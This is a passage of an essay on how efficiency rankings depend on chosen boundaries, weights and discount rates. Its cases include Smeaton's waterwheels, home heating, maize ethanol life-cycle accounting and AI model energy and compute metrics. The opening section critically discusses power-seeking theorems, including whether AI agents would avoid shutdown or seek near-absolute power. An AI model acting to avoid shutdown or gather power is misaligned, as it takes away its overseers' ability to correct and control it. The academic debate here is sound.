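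Thorstad uses the same device against the argument that most agents would avoid shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown situation with a large network of situations that he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between these situations but can never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this, we have an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting situations as much the same, we can no longer infer much from shutdown being one situation and staying switched on being many.

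I think the second answer is clearly better, and it applies to the pools too. Someone who badly wants a blue pool will probably be happy with a green one, so the adviser was wrong to treat the values of the two colors as unrelated. But to decide which outcomes are different enough to count separately, the adviser needs to know which differences matter to the residents, which is information about their ends.

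Thorstad also objects that counting possible values tells us little about any actual agent. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. A method that serves most conceivable ends could therefore be useless for most of the ends people have.

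### What survives without weights

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim against Gallow and against Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney compares options by the sets of *lotteries* they make available, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one option makes available everything that another does and more, it is at least as good for every end and better for some. This is dominance again, with possible ends in place of criteria. For example, an agent that stays alive could usually get the same result as dying by doing nothing. Information that an agent can get without giving anything up is similar, because the agent doesn't have to act on it.

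This argument doesn't require weighting the ends. It would also apply to the town if the fund could still be used to build the pool and waiting had no drawbacks. But Tarsney grants that real options are rarely related in this way, since most choices rule out something that an alternative would have allowed.

He also proves that, without knowing more about an agent's ends, we cannot rank every pair of options by power in a way that reliably predicts which one the agent would choose. Suppose a civil servant will be posted to one of four cities. Under one scheme, she rules out one city and each of the others has a 1/3 chance. Under another, she names a favourite, which has a 1/2 chance, and each of the others has a 1/6 chance. If she dreads one city and likes the rest equally, ruling it out guarantees her a good posting, while naming a favourite gives her only a 5/6 chance of one. If she wants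 one city and dislikes the rest equally, naming it gives her a 1/2 chance of getting it, while ruling out another gives her only 1/3. Even if we know that each city is equally likely to be the one she dreads or wants, we may not know which scheme she would prefer.

Tarsney's main exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with nearly any end would want it, unless they had to give up too much to get it or already expected to do very well without it. This exception may matter a great deal for predicting the behaviour of very capable machines, but it is less relevant to everyday choices such as how to dry clothes.

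### Choosing weights instead of an end

The household's dryer saves time and its drying rack saves electricity, and both savings are useful for most ends. But calling time and electricity convergent instrumental goods doesn't settle how much electricity an hour is worth. Market prices would give a rate, but they would depend on other people's ends, as prices did in Weber's workshop.

Freedom of action does not supply an agreed unit either. Turner and colleagues propose one measure of it. Another, *empowerment*, depends in simple cases on how many situations an agent could reach in a given number of steps. They describe two positions that score the same on empowerment, although only one lets the agent choose its later stops independently of its earlier ones. They prefer their own measure because it takes account of how well the agent could do for different reward functions. Their measure gives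 a common unit for time, energy and money, but only once somebody has chosen the distribution *D*. They point out that even shutdown has the most power under a suitable *D*.

In the household's case, choosing *D* would mean deciding how likely or important each possible use of the evening is. Suppose somebody lists talking, reading and walking, which need time, and baking and having an electrically heated bath, which need electricity. The dryer then serves three of the five ends. If the list instead splits baking into bread, pies and biscuits, the rack serves four of the seven.

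A measure of usefulness for most ends therefore replaces the choice of a single end with a choice of how to divide and weight many possible ends. This can still be an improvement. A town that must invest before it knows what its residents will need has good reason to prefer money it can spend in several ways, and people who disagree about how to spend it may agree on that. But if the adviser can ask the residents what they want, there is no reason to keep weighting every conceivable building equally.

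## Measurement studies: boundaries, prices and time frames

Most engineers know what their customers want. Somebody who orders a mill wants it to grind corn, and an engineer can build two kinds of mill and measure which gets more work out of the same stream. Ellul believed that measurement leaves nothing to choose, and if that is ever true, it should be true in a case like this.

### Smeaton's waterwheels

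The English engineer John Smeaton, in *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind* (1759), compared two kinds of waterwheel. An undershot wheel dips into a stream, which pushes against its blades. An overshot wheel has buckets that fill at the top, and the weight of the water carries them down. Theory was little help in choosing between them. Smeaton thought that someone reasoning without experiments would expect both wheels to get the same work from the same water falling the same distance. The French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor had calculated that an undershot wheel would do six times as much work as an overshot one.

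Smeaton built a model with a wheel about two feet across. Water ran onto the wheel from a tank that a pump kept at a fixed level, and the wheel wound up a cord that lifted a weight. He calculated the "power" of the water by multiplying its weight by the distance it fell in a minute, and the "effect" by multiplying the weight lifted by the distance it rose in a minute. He varied the load to find the greatest effect. In one undershot run the power was 3,970 and the effect was 1,266, or 32 per cent of the power. In an overshot run the effect was 66 per cent of the power. He concluded from all his experiments that an overshot wheel gets about twice as much work out of the same water and the same fall. He published only after trying his results on full-size mills.

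The hydraulic engineer Peter Ewart wrote in 1808 that undershot wheels had become rare and that nobody built new ones where the aim was to save power (cited in Baracca 2023, *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency*).

Still, Smeaton couldn't calculate either percentage until he had decided where the water's fall begins and ends. His data for the same two runs give several answers:

| Wheel | What counts as the power of the water | Effect as a share of power |
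|---|---|---|
| Undershot | The 30 inches of water in the tank | 16% |
| Undershot | The 15-inch fall that would give the water its speed at the wheel | 32% |
| Undershot | The same, less what the water still carries as it leaves | 36% |
| Overshot | The whole 30-inch descent | 66% |
| Overshot | The 24-inch height of the wheel | 82% |

Smeaton did not work out the figure of 16 per cent. He used the 15-inch fall because the model's small opening slowed the water, which would hardly happen at a large mill. For the overshot wheel he preferred the whole descent, since anyone who wanted to use the water again would have to lift it all the way back. He also counted friction as part of the effect, because he wanted to know what the water did to the wheel. A miller who counted only the load the undershot wheel lifted would get 29 per cent instead of 32.

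These decisions are sensible, and none of them affects the ranking. The overshot wheel beats the undershot wheel on every line of the table. Even its worst run, at 52 per cent of the whole descent, was better than the undershot wheel's most favourable figure. So for anyone who wants the most work from a given quantity and fall of water, Smeaton's answer is as determinate as Ellul's view requires.

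### What Smeaton's ratio leaves out

Mill owners had to pay for more than water. The Tide Mill Institute's *Water Mills and Wheels* quotes the historian Terry Reynolds as explaining that an overshot wheel was usually more expensive because it needed a dam and a raised channel to bring water to the top. Some sites did not have enough fall for one. Historic Bethlehem's *Stronger than One Hundred Men* says the Moravian settlers of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, knew the best water technology of their time but put undershot wheels in their saw mill, oil mill and waterworks because the creek had only a small fall. By the 1770s the millers there were also arguing over who could use the water. The town eventually gave the waterworks priority for most of the day. Testing the wheels could not have settled the matter, because it depended on the relative importance of tap water and linseed oil.

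Smeaton did not always recommend the setting with the highest ratio. His overshot wheel did the most work at about 20 turns a minute, but he thought 30 turns best "for practice". The faster wheel lost about a twentieth of the effect but allowed smaller buckets and put less strain on every part.

Mathematicians had long recommended setting windmill sails at 35 degrees to the plane in which they turn. In his experiments, Smeaton found that this angle was the best for starting a mill but the worst he tried for doing work once it was moving. Sails of the Dutch pattern did twice as much work. He also found that adding cloth to sails of a fixed length helped considerably at first, but that beyond a certain point the work increased more slowly than the cloth. His largest sails did 42 per cent more work than a smaller set of the same length, but used about 2.3 times as much cloth, which a sudden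 squall could tear. An owner with no room for longer sails might still want the larger set for the extra work it did.

In *The Mantra of Efficiency*, the historian Jennifer Karns Alexander (2008) sees the pursuit of mastery through surveillance, discipline and control as a common theme in the many uses of efficiency since then. Sutton (2009), reviewing the book, says that Alexander traces the most powerful modern concepts of efficiency to the study of machines in eighteenth-century England. Baracca interprets that origin politically, arguing that Smeaton's measure counts only work that produces goods for sale and so hides housework. This seems to read too much into the measure, since weight times height applies equally to a sack of flour and a basket of the family's washing. The measure does leave out the cost of the dam, which was the omission that mattered to mill owners.

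### One room, several boundaries

*Efficiency Animals*, a book chapter by an engineer, discusses Alexander's distinction between bounded and arbitrary efficiency. Arbitrary efficiency is a ratio that someone chooses to suit a purpose. The chapter's example is low drag, which is efficient in a wing but inefficient in a parachute. Bounded efficiency is the share of energy that remains after a conversion. It must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, and the chapter calls it independent of the observer. Domestic heating is a good test of that claim because it involves only energy and one simple result.

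An electric heater turns all its electricity into heat, so it is 100 per cent efficient in the home. A good gas boiler might reach 90 per cent. But if the electricity comes from a power station that turns 40 per cent of its fuel into electricity, 40 per cent of the fuel's energy reaches the room, and the boiler is more than twice as efficient. The US Department of Energy's *Electric resistance heating* puts typical generators lower, at about 30 per cent. Both rankings are correct. A government that wants to burn less gas should use the second rather than the first, though the second is no use to a tenant choosing a heater for a flat with no gas supply.

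Manufacturers can truthfully rate a heat pump as 300 per cent efficient. It uses 1 unit of electricity to bring in 2 units of heat from the cold air outside, so the room gains 3 units. If we counted the outside heat as an input, the rating would be 100 per cent. Lior and Zhang (2007), in *Energy, exergy, and Second Law performance criteria*, explain that engineers usually count only the inputs the owner pays for. An efficiency rating therefore depends on someone deciding which inputs to count, as well as which outputs are useful.

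Lior and Zhang also point out that a plant's measured efficiency depends on how we count the electricity it uses itself. Suppose a power station burns 100 units of fuel and generates 50 of electricity, of which its own pumps use 5. Its efficiency is 45 per cent if we subtract those 5 units from the output, but nearly 48 per cent (50 divided by 105) if we add them to the input. They say the second method favours the company selling the equipment.

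The boundary matters much more in their figures for energy payback, the time a power plant needs to generate as much energy as it took to build. They give 3.6 years for a coal plant, 2 to 6 years for solar panels and three to eight months for a wind turbine, so some solar panels take longer than the coal plant. But the coal plant's figure leaves out the coal it burns. Lior and Zhang say that a more consistent definition would include the fuel burnt over the plant's lifetime, and a coal plant would then never reach payback, since it always burns more energy than it delivers.

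### Does the second law settle it?

One possible standard of efficiency is the best device that the laws of physics allow. *Efficient use of energy* (*Physics Today*, 1975), a summary of a study for the American Physical Society, recommends comparing every device with that standard. The *first-law efficiency* of a device is the energy it usefully transfers divided by the energy put in. Its *second-law efficiency* is the heat or work it usefully transfers divided by the most that any device could transfer for the same purpose with the same input.

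For a room at temperature *T* when the outside air is at *T*₀, both measured from absolute zero, the second law of thermodynamics limits the heat that one unit of electricity can deliver to

$$\frac{T}{T-T_0}=\frac{293}{293-273}\approx 14.7$$

units when it is 20°C inside and 0°C outside. The electric heater delivers 1 unit, so it scores about 7 per cent. The heat pump delivers 3 and scores about 20 per cent.

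| | Heat per unit of energy bought | Heat per unit of fuel burnt | Second-law efficiency, counting energy bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric heater | 100% | 40% | 7% |
| Gas boiler | 90% | 90% | 6% |
| Heat pump | 300% | 120% | 20% |

(The boiler's score assumes that nearly all the energy in gas could, in principle, do work.)

The second law lets us calculate how far all three devices fall short of the theoretical maximum, which is useful to an inventor, but we still have to choose a boundary. For this one task, the last column is the first divided by 14.7, so it ranks the devices in the same order. If we start from the fuel instead, the heater drops to under 3 per cent and the boiler overtakes it again.

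The ideal also depends on how we define the task, and Physics Today concedes that some arbitrariness is inevitable. It calculates that a furnace with a first-law efficiency of 60 per cent, supplying air at 43°C when it is freezing outside, has a second-law efficiency of 8.2 per cent. If the task is to keep the room at 20°C, the figure for the same furnace is about 4 per cent. The owner's aim might instead be to feel comfortable, in which case the best possible method could begin with insulation or a jersey.

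An ideal heat pump would also have to work infinitely slowly. Smeaton's overshot wheel similarly did more work the slower it turned, until it jammed. The National Academies' *Real Prospects for Energy Efficiency in the United States* (2010) suggests comparing a real process with the best one possible at a chosen speed. This standard is more practical, but physics does not determine which speed to choose.

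### Costs now and savings later

The heat pump may beat the electric heater on every energy measure and still be a poor purchase. Suppose it costs £800 more and saves £70 a year for 20 years. The savings add up to £1,400, but most people would rather have £70 today than in 2040, if only because they could invest it. Economists allow for this with a *discount rate*. At a rate *r*, a saving of £70 in *t* years' time is worth 70/(1 + *r*)ᵗ today, so the 20 savings together are worth

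$$\sum_{t=1}^{20}\frac{70}{(1+r)^t}.$$

At a discount rate of 3 per cent this comes to £1,041 and the heat pump is worth buying, but at 7 per cent it comes to £742 and the heat pump isn't. The result changes at about 6 per cent, although the machine, the weather and the price of electricity stay the same.

A household that has to borrow at 7 per cent can use that rate to judge whether an investment would lose money. Choosing a rate is harder for a government. In 2003 the White House budget office told US agencies to assess regulations at both 3 and 7 per cent. The higher rate roughly reflected what private investors could earn, and the lower one how much less people value spending in the future than spending now. A project's benefits can easily exceed its costs at one rate but not at the other.

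Changing the number of years has a similar effect. At 3 per cent the heat pump takes about 14 years to repay its extra cost. A landlord who buys it while the tenants pay the electricity bills may never recover any of that cost.

### Three ways to rank a maize field

Farming has more kinds of input than heating, and people disagree more about which are scarce. In 1973, as oil prices rose, the ecologist David Pimentel and colleagues at Cornell University added up the energy that American farmers used to grow maize, including the energy needed to make their machinery and fertiliser. Pimentel later did the same for Mexican farmers who worked with an axe and a hoe. Converted to common units, the results are roughly as follows:

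| | Kilograms per hour of work | Kilograms per hectare | Food energy per unit of energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, by hand | 1.7 | 1,900 | 10.7 |
| United States, 1945 | 38 | 2,100 | 3.7 |
| United States, 1970 | 230 | 5,100 | 2.8 |

The American farmers of 1970 rank first by labour and land, and last by energy. Which column matters most depends on what people are short of. A village with plenty of workers but no money for diesel has good reason to look at the energy column, while a country whose farm workers have left for the cities has good reason to look at the labour column. The energy column is harder to interpret than it looks, because it leaves out sunlight and counts a calorie of diesel as equal to a calorie of maize. People can't eat diesel, so a farmer may gain a lot by burning it to grow more maize.

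Later figures are more favourable to Ellul. In 2005 Pimentel and Tad Patzek estimated that American farmers got about 8,700 kilograms per hectare with 11.4 hours of work, and 3.8 units of food energy for each unit they used. On these numbers, modern farming dominates the farming of 1945, but not if one also counts fertiliser running into rivers.

### Who gets charged for the cattle feed

Pimentel and Patzek used their maize figures to criticise ethanol, which American refiners make from maize and blend into petrol. They calculated that making the ethanol takes 29 per cent more fossil energy than it contains, in which case drivers would use less fossil fuel by burning it directly.

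This was a form of *life-cycle assessment*, which adds up a product's inputs and emissions from raw materials to disposal. The analyst needs an *allocation rule* whenever one process makes several products. For example, an ethanol plant also makes cattle feed from the leftover grain. Suppose, using invented figures, that growing the maize and running the plant takes 120 units of energy and yields the feed plus ethanol containing 100 units.

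| How to divide the 120 units | Charged to the ethanol | Energy returned per unit used |
|---|---|---|
| All to the ethanol | 120 | 0.83 |
| By price, if ethanol earns 80% of the revenue | 96 | 1.04 |
| Subtract the 25 units needed to make the same feed another way | 95 | 1.05 |
| By weight, if half the product is feed | 60 | 1.67 |

Ethanol shows a net energy loss under the first rule and a net gain under the others. In 2006 Alexander Farrell and colleagues at Berkeley compared six studies of real ethanol production. They found that the studies reporting a loss had ignored the feed and used some outdated data, and that ethanol returned more energy than it took once they corrected for this. Charging all the energy to the ethanol is hard to defend, because farmers buy the feed and would otherwise have to grow something else. There is much less reason to divide the energy by price rather than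 by weight, but the two give very different results in the table.

A wider boundary then reversed the ranking again, this time for greenhouse gases. In 2008 Timothy Searchinger and colleagues estimated emissions at 92 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule for petrol and 74 for ethanol. But when American farmers sell maize for fuel, food prices rise and farmers elsewhere clear forest and grassland to grow more. Including the carbon released by this clearing, spread over 30 years of ethanol production, raised ethanol's figure to 177 grams. They estimated that the savings from burning less petrol would take 167 years to offset the carbon released by clearing land.

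Much of the argument since then has been about facts. In 2010 Thomas Hertel and colleagues estimated the release from land at about a quarter of Searchinger's figure, or 27 grams. Adding this to the original 74 still leaves ethanol worse than petrol over 30 years. If the same release is spread over 60 years, it adds about 13 grams, and ethanol is better than petrol. Better data on forests would narrow the disagreement about the size of the release, but would not settle whether to use 30 years or 60.

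### Putting a price on harm

Private accounts usually leave out the cleared forest because its loss is an externality, a harm to people who neither make nor buy the fuel. Economists often propose to correct the accounts by putting a price on each harm. A firm that had to pay for its smoke would treat clean air as one more input, and if the price were right, the cheapest method would also be the best for everyone.

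Even ordinary prices can reverse a ranking. The heat pump delivers 3 units of heat per unit of electricity and the boiler 0.9 per unit of gas, so the heat pump is cheaper to run only if electricity costs less than about 3.3 times as much as gas. In Britain, electricity has often cost around four times as much, partly because governments have charged the cost of environmental policies mainly to electricity bills. A household that wants the lowest bills may then choose the boiler and burn more fuel.

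Harms to health have no market price, so economists often estimate one from what people will pay to reduce a small risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. British transport planners value preventing a death at a little over £2 million, and the US Department of Transportation values it at more than $13 million. If a £30 million filter for a power station would prevent ten early deaths, it would cost £3 million per death prevented, which is too much by the British figure but well within the American one. The American figure is higher partly because Americans are richer, which is a doubtful reason for giving them cleaner air.

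Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus estimated such damages for the whole US economy in 2011. They found that air pollution from coal-fired power stations caused damage worth 0.8 to 5.6 times the value the industry added, depending partly on how they priced early deaths. The industry added more value than it destroyed only near the bottom of that range.

The discount rate is one of the biggest influences on the estimated cost of future harm. Damage of £1 million in 100 years' time counts as about £52,000 today at 3 per cent and about £1,150 at 7 per cent. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 with 2 per cent and $340 with 1.5 per cent. On these estimates, a cement works that could avoid a tonne for $150 should do so if the rate is 2 per cent, but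 not if it is 2.5.

Some discounting is easy to justify. If people in 2126 are much richer than we are, an extra pound will do less for them. But an economist who also gives their welfare less weight simply because it comes later is making a moral judgement about people who cannot object to it.

### Rankings that survive

Analysts have rules for dealing with this. ISO 14044, the international standard for life-cycle assessment, requires them to state the common service on which the comparison is based, such as heating a particular flat for one winter, and to say where the boundary lies and why. They should avoid allocating the burden between products if they can, by studying the processes separately or by widening the system to include what the by-product replaces. If they can't, they should divide the burden by some physical relationship, and only then by something like price. Where several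 rules seem applicable, they must show how the results differ between them. Under the standard, weighting different kinds of harm involves value choices, and such weights are prohibited in comparisons meant for the public.

An explicit boundary can still be a bad one, and two studies that both follow the standard can disagree. But the requirement to try several assumptions, known as *sensitivity analysis*, answers the objection that efficiency figures can be made to prove anything. The overshot wheel was more efficient than the undershot wheel however Smeaton counted the fall. A heat pump delivers more heat per unit of energy than an electric heater, whether we count the electricity or the fuel used to generate it, and no discount rate or carbon price changes that. The Department of Energy does make one exception to its recommendation of heat pumps, for climates with so few cold days that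 the cost of heating hardly matters. There the comparison depends on the purchase price.

Sensitivity analysis can also reduce a vague disagreement to a single question. A couple arguing about the £800 heat pump need only agree on whether the discount rate is above or below 6 per cent. If one of them would use 2 per cent and the other 5, both rates favour buying it.

It is hard to decide which assumptions to test. An analyst who tests discount rates from 1 to 5 per cent will report that the heat pump is worth buying under every assumption, and one who tests rates up to 8 per cent will report that the answer is uncertain. Some limits are easy to defend, such as not valuing cattle feed at zero when farmers are paying for it. Others depend on how much we think we owe to people not yet born, and an analyst who sets such a limit has already taken a position on that question.

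## Measurement studies: the efficiency of AI models

Engineers who compare AI models have better data than Smeaton had about his waterwheels. They can count every number a model stores and every multiplication it performs, and run two models on the same chips with the same test questions. If poor measurement were the only reason efficiency rankings disagreed, rankings of AI models should agree.

### Parameters, operations and speed

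Most AI models are neural networks, which pass data through a series of layers that each do many simple calculations. Researchers usually measure a network's efficiency in three ways. They count its *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts), count the *operations* (multiplications and additions) it needs to process one example, or time it on a particular machine. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that researchers often report only one or two of these measures because they assume the others would lead to the same conclusion.

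They trained a set of image-recognition networks, making some deeper, with more layers, and others wider, with larger layers. Two of the networks were almost equally accurate:

| | Deep network (32 layers) | Wide network (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Images identified correctly | 58.8% | 58.3% |
| Parameters | 65 million | 102 million |
| Operations per image | 2.98 billion | 4.44 billion |
| Time per image | 0.43 ms | 0.35 ms |

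The deep network needs a third fewer operations than the wide one but takes about a quarter longer. Each layer needs the results of the one before, so the chips have to work through 32 layers in turn, whereas they can do many of the multiplications within a wide layer at once. The deep network dominates the wide one if only parameters and operations count, but neither dominates if speed counts too.

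Elsewhere in the same data, one network does dominate another. A network with 16 layers was more accurate than one of the wider networks (51.5 per cent against 50.3), had fewer parameters, needed fewer operations and was just as fast, at least on the chips Dehghani and colleagues used.

The three measures can give different results for other reasons. A network that reuses the same parameters in several layers has less to store but just as much to calculate. A mixture-of-experts network has a great many parameters but uses only some of them on each example, so it looks inefficient if judged by its parameter count but efficient if judged by the amount of calculation. Chips can also spend longer fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them.

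A network's speed depends on the chip and on how well the software is written, so a result from a data centre may not hold on a phone. A phone maker also needs the network to fit in the phone's memory, however fast it is, so memory use matters in its own right and not only as a proxy for speed.

Comparing methods by how much training they need is also difficult, because some settings make a network improve quickly but level off at a lower accuracy than other settings would reach. Which settings need less training therefore depends on how much accuracy the team wants. Much as Feenberg argued about the bicycle, Dehghani and colleagues add that methods that seem to train faster attract more users and therefore more improvements, which may leave researchers stuck with a second-rate design.

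### Two figures for the same prompt

Energy seems a better measure than any of these, since somebody has to generate it and pay for it. In Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Google's researchers report how much electricity the company used to answer the median text prompt (a user's question or instruction) in its Gemini app in May 2025. They give two answers, in watt-hours:

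| | Narrow figure | Comprehensive figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory alongside them | not counted | 0.06 |
| Machines kept idle in reserve | not counted | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overheads | not counted | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The figures for the AI chips differ because the narrow one covers only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Elsworth and colleagues chose it to resemble earlier studies, which mostly measured a busy chip on a test bench. An engineer comparing two chips might reasonably prefer a figure like this. The comprehensive figure is better for estimating how much energy the service uses, though it leaves out the energy used by model training, networks outside Google's data centres and the user's device.

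Even the comprehensive figure can mislead someone planning a power station, because it is a median. If one prompt in a hundred used 50 watt-hours and the rest used 0.24, the median would be 0.24 but the mean would be about 0.74, and the power station has to supply the mean multiplied by the number of prompts. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median so that a few very demanding prompts would not distort the estimate for a typical one, which is a good reason if the reader is a typical user.

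Estimates of carbon emissions also depend on whether we choose to credit Google with the clean energy it bought. In 2024 the grids that supplied its data centres emitted 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The credit lowers this to 94 grams. Elsworth and colleagues use the lower figure and arrive at 0.03 grams per prompt, including a share of the emissions from making the hardware. The higher figure would give about 0.09 grams.

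The paper also reports that the energy used for a median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year, mostly because of improvements to the models. The drop is impressive even if the prompts and models differed between the two years.

Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not say what the figure included. In independent tests, two groups measured the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and got results that differed by a factor of six.

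### Counting a model's whole life

Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should apply life-cycle assessment to AI models, as analysts already do to fuels and appliances. They object that most studies cover a single stage, such as one training run or one answer, when a saving at one stage can raise costs at another. They would begin by fixing the service to compare, such as a batch of answered requests, and then calculate its cost as

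$$C=c+\frac{t}{L}H+\frac{E+T}{N}.$$

Here *c* is the cost of running the model on the batch, *H* is the cost of making the hardware, and *t*/*L* is the share of the hardware's lifetime the batch takes up. *E* and *T* are the costs of experiments and of the final training run, which are spread over the *N* batches the model handles before it is retired.

To see why *N* matters, suppose two models give equally good answers and ignore the hardware. Training model P took 1 gigawatt-hour, experiments included, and each answer takes 0.2 watt-hours. Training model Q took 4 gigawatt-hours, but each answer takes only 0.1. (These figures are invented.)

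| Requests answered | P, watt-hours per request | Q, watt-hours per request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 30 billion | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 100 billion | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Q is more efficient only if it receives more than 30 billion requests. The developer has to choose between P and Q before training either, without knowing when a rival might release something better. In a real case, Fernandez and colleagues similarly find that emissions per request for OLMo 2, a small open model, depend heavily on total use until people have used it at least tens of billions of times.

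They concede that some of the necessary data are secret and that nobody has settled how to divide the cost of making a chip among the jobs it does. Their example divides it by time, which is simple but leaves the cost of the chip's idle hours unassigned. An analyst could equally assign that cost to the prompts that arrive at the busiest times, since the company keeps spare machines mainly for them.

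### The same result with less compute

Researchers also try to measure how fast methods for building AI models are improving. They usually ask how much less *compute* (the total number of operations in training) a developer needs this year to match last year's result.

That requires a scale for results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that

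$$C=k\log F+b,$$

where *C* is the capability score, *F* is the training compute, *k* is how much extra compute raises the score, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If better methods raise *b* by Δ*b*, a developer can reach the same score with compute smaller by a factor of *e* to the power Δ*b*/*k*.

Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

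The estimate is very uncertain. Using one Llama family instead of another changes the yearly gain from a factor of 4 to a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. More data would narrow this range. But Ho and colleagues also get a central estimate of 6 if they follow the models with the highest scores, and 9 if they follow the models with the best methods for their compute. These estimates measure different things, so more data would not necessarily make them agree.

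The capability score depends on which tests are included and how they are divided. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice as much, even though no model had changed. They also found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A company that wants a model for programmers could therefore get a different ranking, and possibly a different rate of progress, if it chose its own tests.

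### Progress compared with what?

The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small LSTMs, an older type of language model that processes text one word after another, and small Transformers, the design that replaced it. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the project.

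This affects how we divide the credit for past progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributed about a fifth of nine years' gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, but noted that this might be too low if the design also made extra compute more useful. Gundlach and colleagues, in a version of their paper revised in 2026, attribute 72 per cent of the gains they could account for to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. They estimate the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360-fold for a large project, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier study. For a very small project, the gain may have been only about 20-fold. A university laboratory and a large company could therefore adopt the same methods, and the company would gain over a hundred times more.

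They also show that the rate of progress depends on the model used for comparison. If a developer builds mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute every year but never changes the design, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as projects get bigger. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the models are always about twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. A historian might want the comparison with LSTMs, but it is the wrong one for an investor who wants to know whether next year's methods will be better than this year's.

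Gundlach and colleagues got the large multipliers by extending trends from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to projects many thousands of times larger. They admit that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the point about reference models does not depend on the exact multipliers, as long as the gap widens with scale.

All these estimates count only the compute used in training. Some recent models work through a problem at length before answering, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. It also increases the compute needed for every answer. A developer could therefore report a large gain in training efficiency even though the model takes more compute to use.

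### What researchers want efficiency for

A researcher who halves the cost of a calculation can spend half as much or do twice as many calculations for the same money. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of which use researchers had in mind. They took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and noted every quality treated as desirable in over 3,500 sentences.

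Efficiency appeared as a value in 84 per cent of the papers, but only 15 per cent of those papers valued methods that need few resources. Many presented evidence that greater efficiency allowed larger models or more data. None presented evidence that it could help people with few resources do such work, or that it could reduce emissions or the need for hardware.

The 15 per cent figure depends partly on how the team sorted its labels. Birhane and colleagues merged labels such as "low cost", "energy efficiency" and "memory efficiency" into efficiency but kept "requires few resources" separate. A paper that praised a method for saving memory would therefore count towards the 84 per cent but not the 15. The readers also agreed only moderately about which values a given paper expressed, and highly cited papers may be more ambitious than ordinary ones. The absence of any evidence about saving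 hardware or helping poorer researchers is more informative, because it does not depend on how the team separated the two labels.

Fernandez and colleagues discuss what may happen when people use efficiency to do more. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount people burned. AI may follow the same pattern, with people asking for more answers as each one gets cheaper. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the problem would then be how to allocate limited electricity and land to get the most output. But somebody would have to decide how much a medical diagnosis counts towards that output compared with a funny picture of a cat, and a measure of energy per prompt gives them equal weight.

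### Better reporting and who pays

Companies could end some of these disagreements by publishing more. If OpenAI said what its figure of 0.34 watt-hours included, analysts could compare it with Google's. If developers published the number of requests their models had answered, analysts wouldn't have to guess how to divide the resources used in training among those requests. Estimates of AI's water use differ by orders of magnitude, partly because only some include water used at power stations. Reporting that water separately would remove the confusion.

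Even with complete figures, people would disagree about methods that shift a burden from one person to another. For example, a company can save energy by collecting prompts and processing them together, but its users then wait longer. Suppose this saves 0.1 watt-hours per prompt and adds one second to the wait. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, the company saves 0.002p. If the user's time is worth £15 an hour, the extra second is worth about 0.4p, roughly 200 times as much. The company has a reason to care about the delay only if impatient users leave. A user who is doing something else in the meantime may not mind the wait, and a resident who worries about a new power station might think everyone should accept it.

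Cooling creates a similar conflict between electricity and water. Google often cools its data centres with water because this takes less electricity, but the water evaporates, and people nearby may need it. Elsworth and colleagues say that new data centres in places where water is scarce will normally use air cooling instead. That decision makes Google less efficient if we measure only energy per prompt.

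## Historical case studies: how designs came to be called efficient

A machine design that beat its rivals nearly always looks like the efficient one now, because engineers have spent decades improving it and buyers have stopped asking for whatever its rivals did better. To find out whether it was more efficient at the time, a historian has to go back to the original dispute and ask who compared the machines, what they measured and why they stopped arguing.

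### The high-wheeler and the safety bicycle

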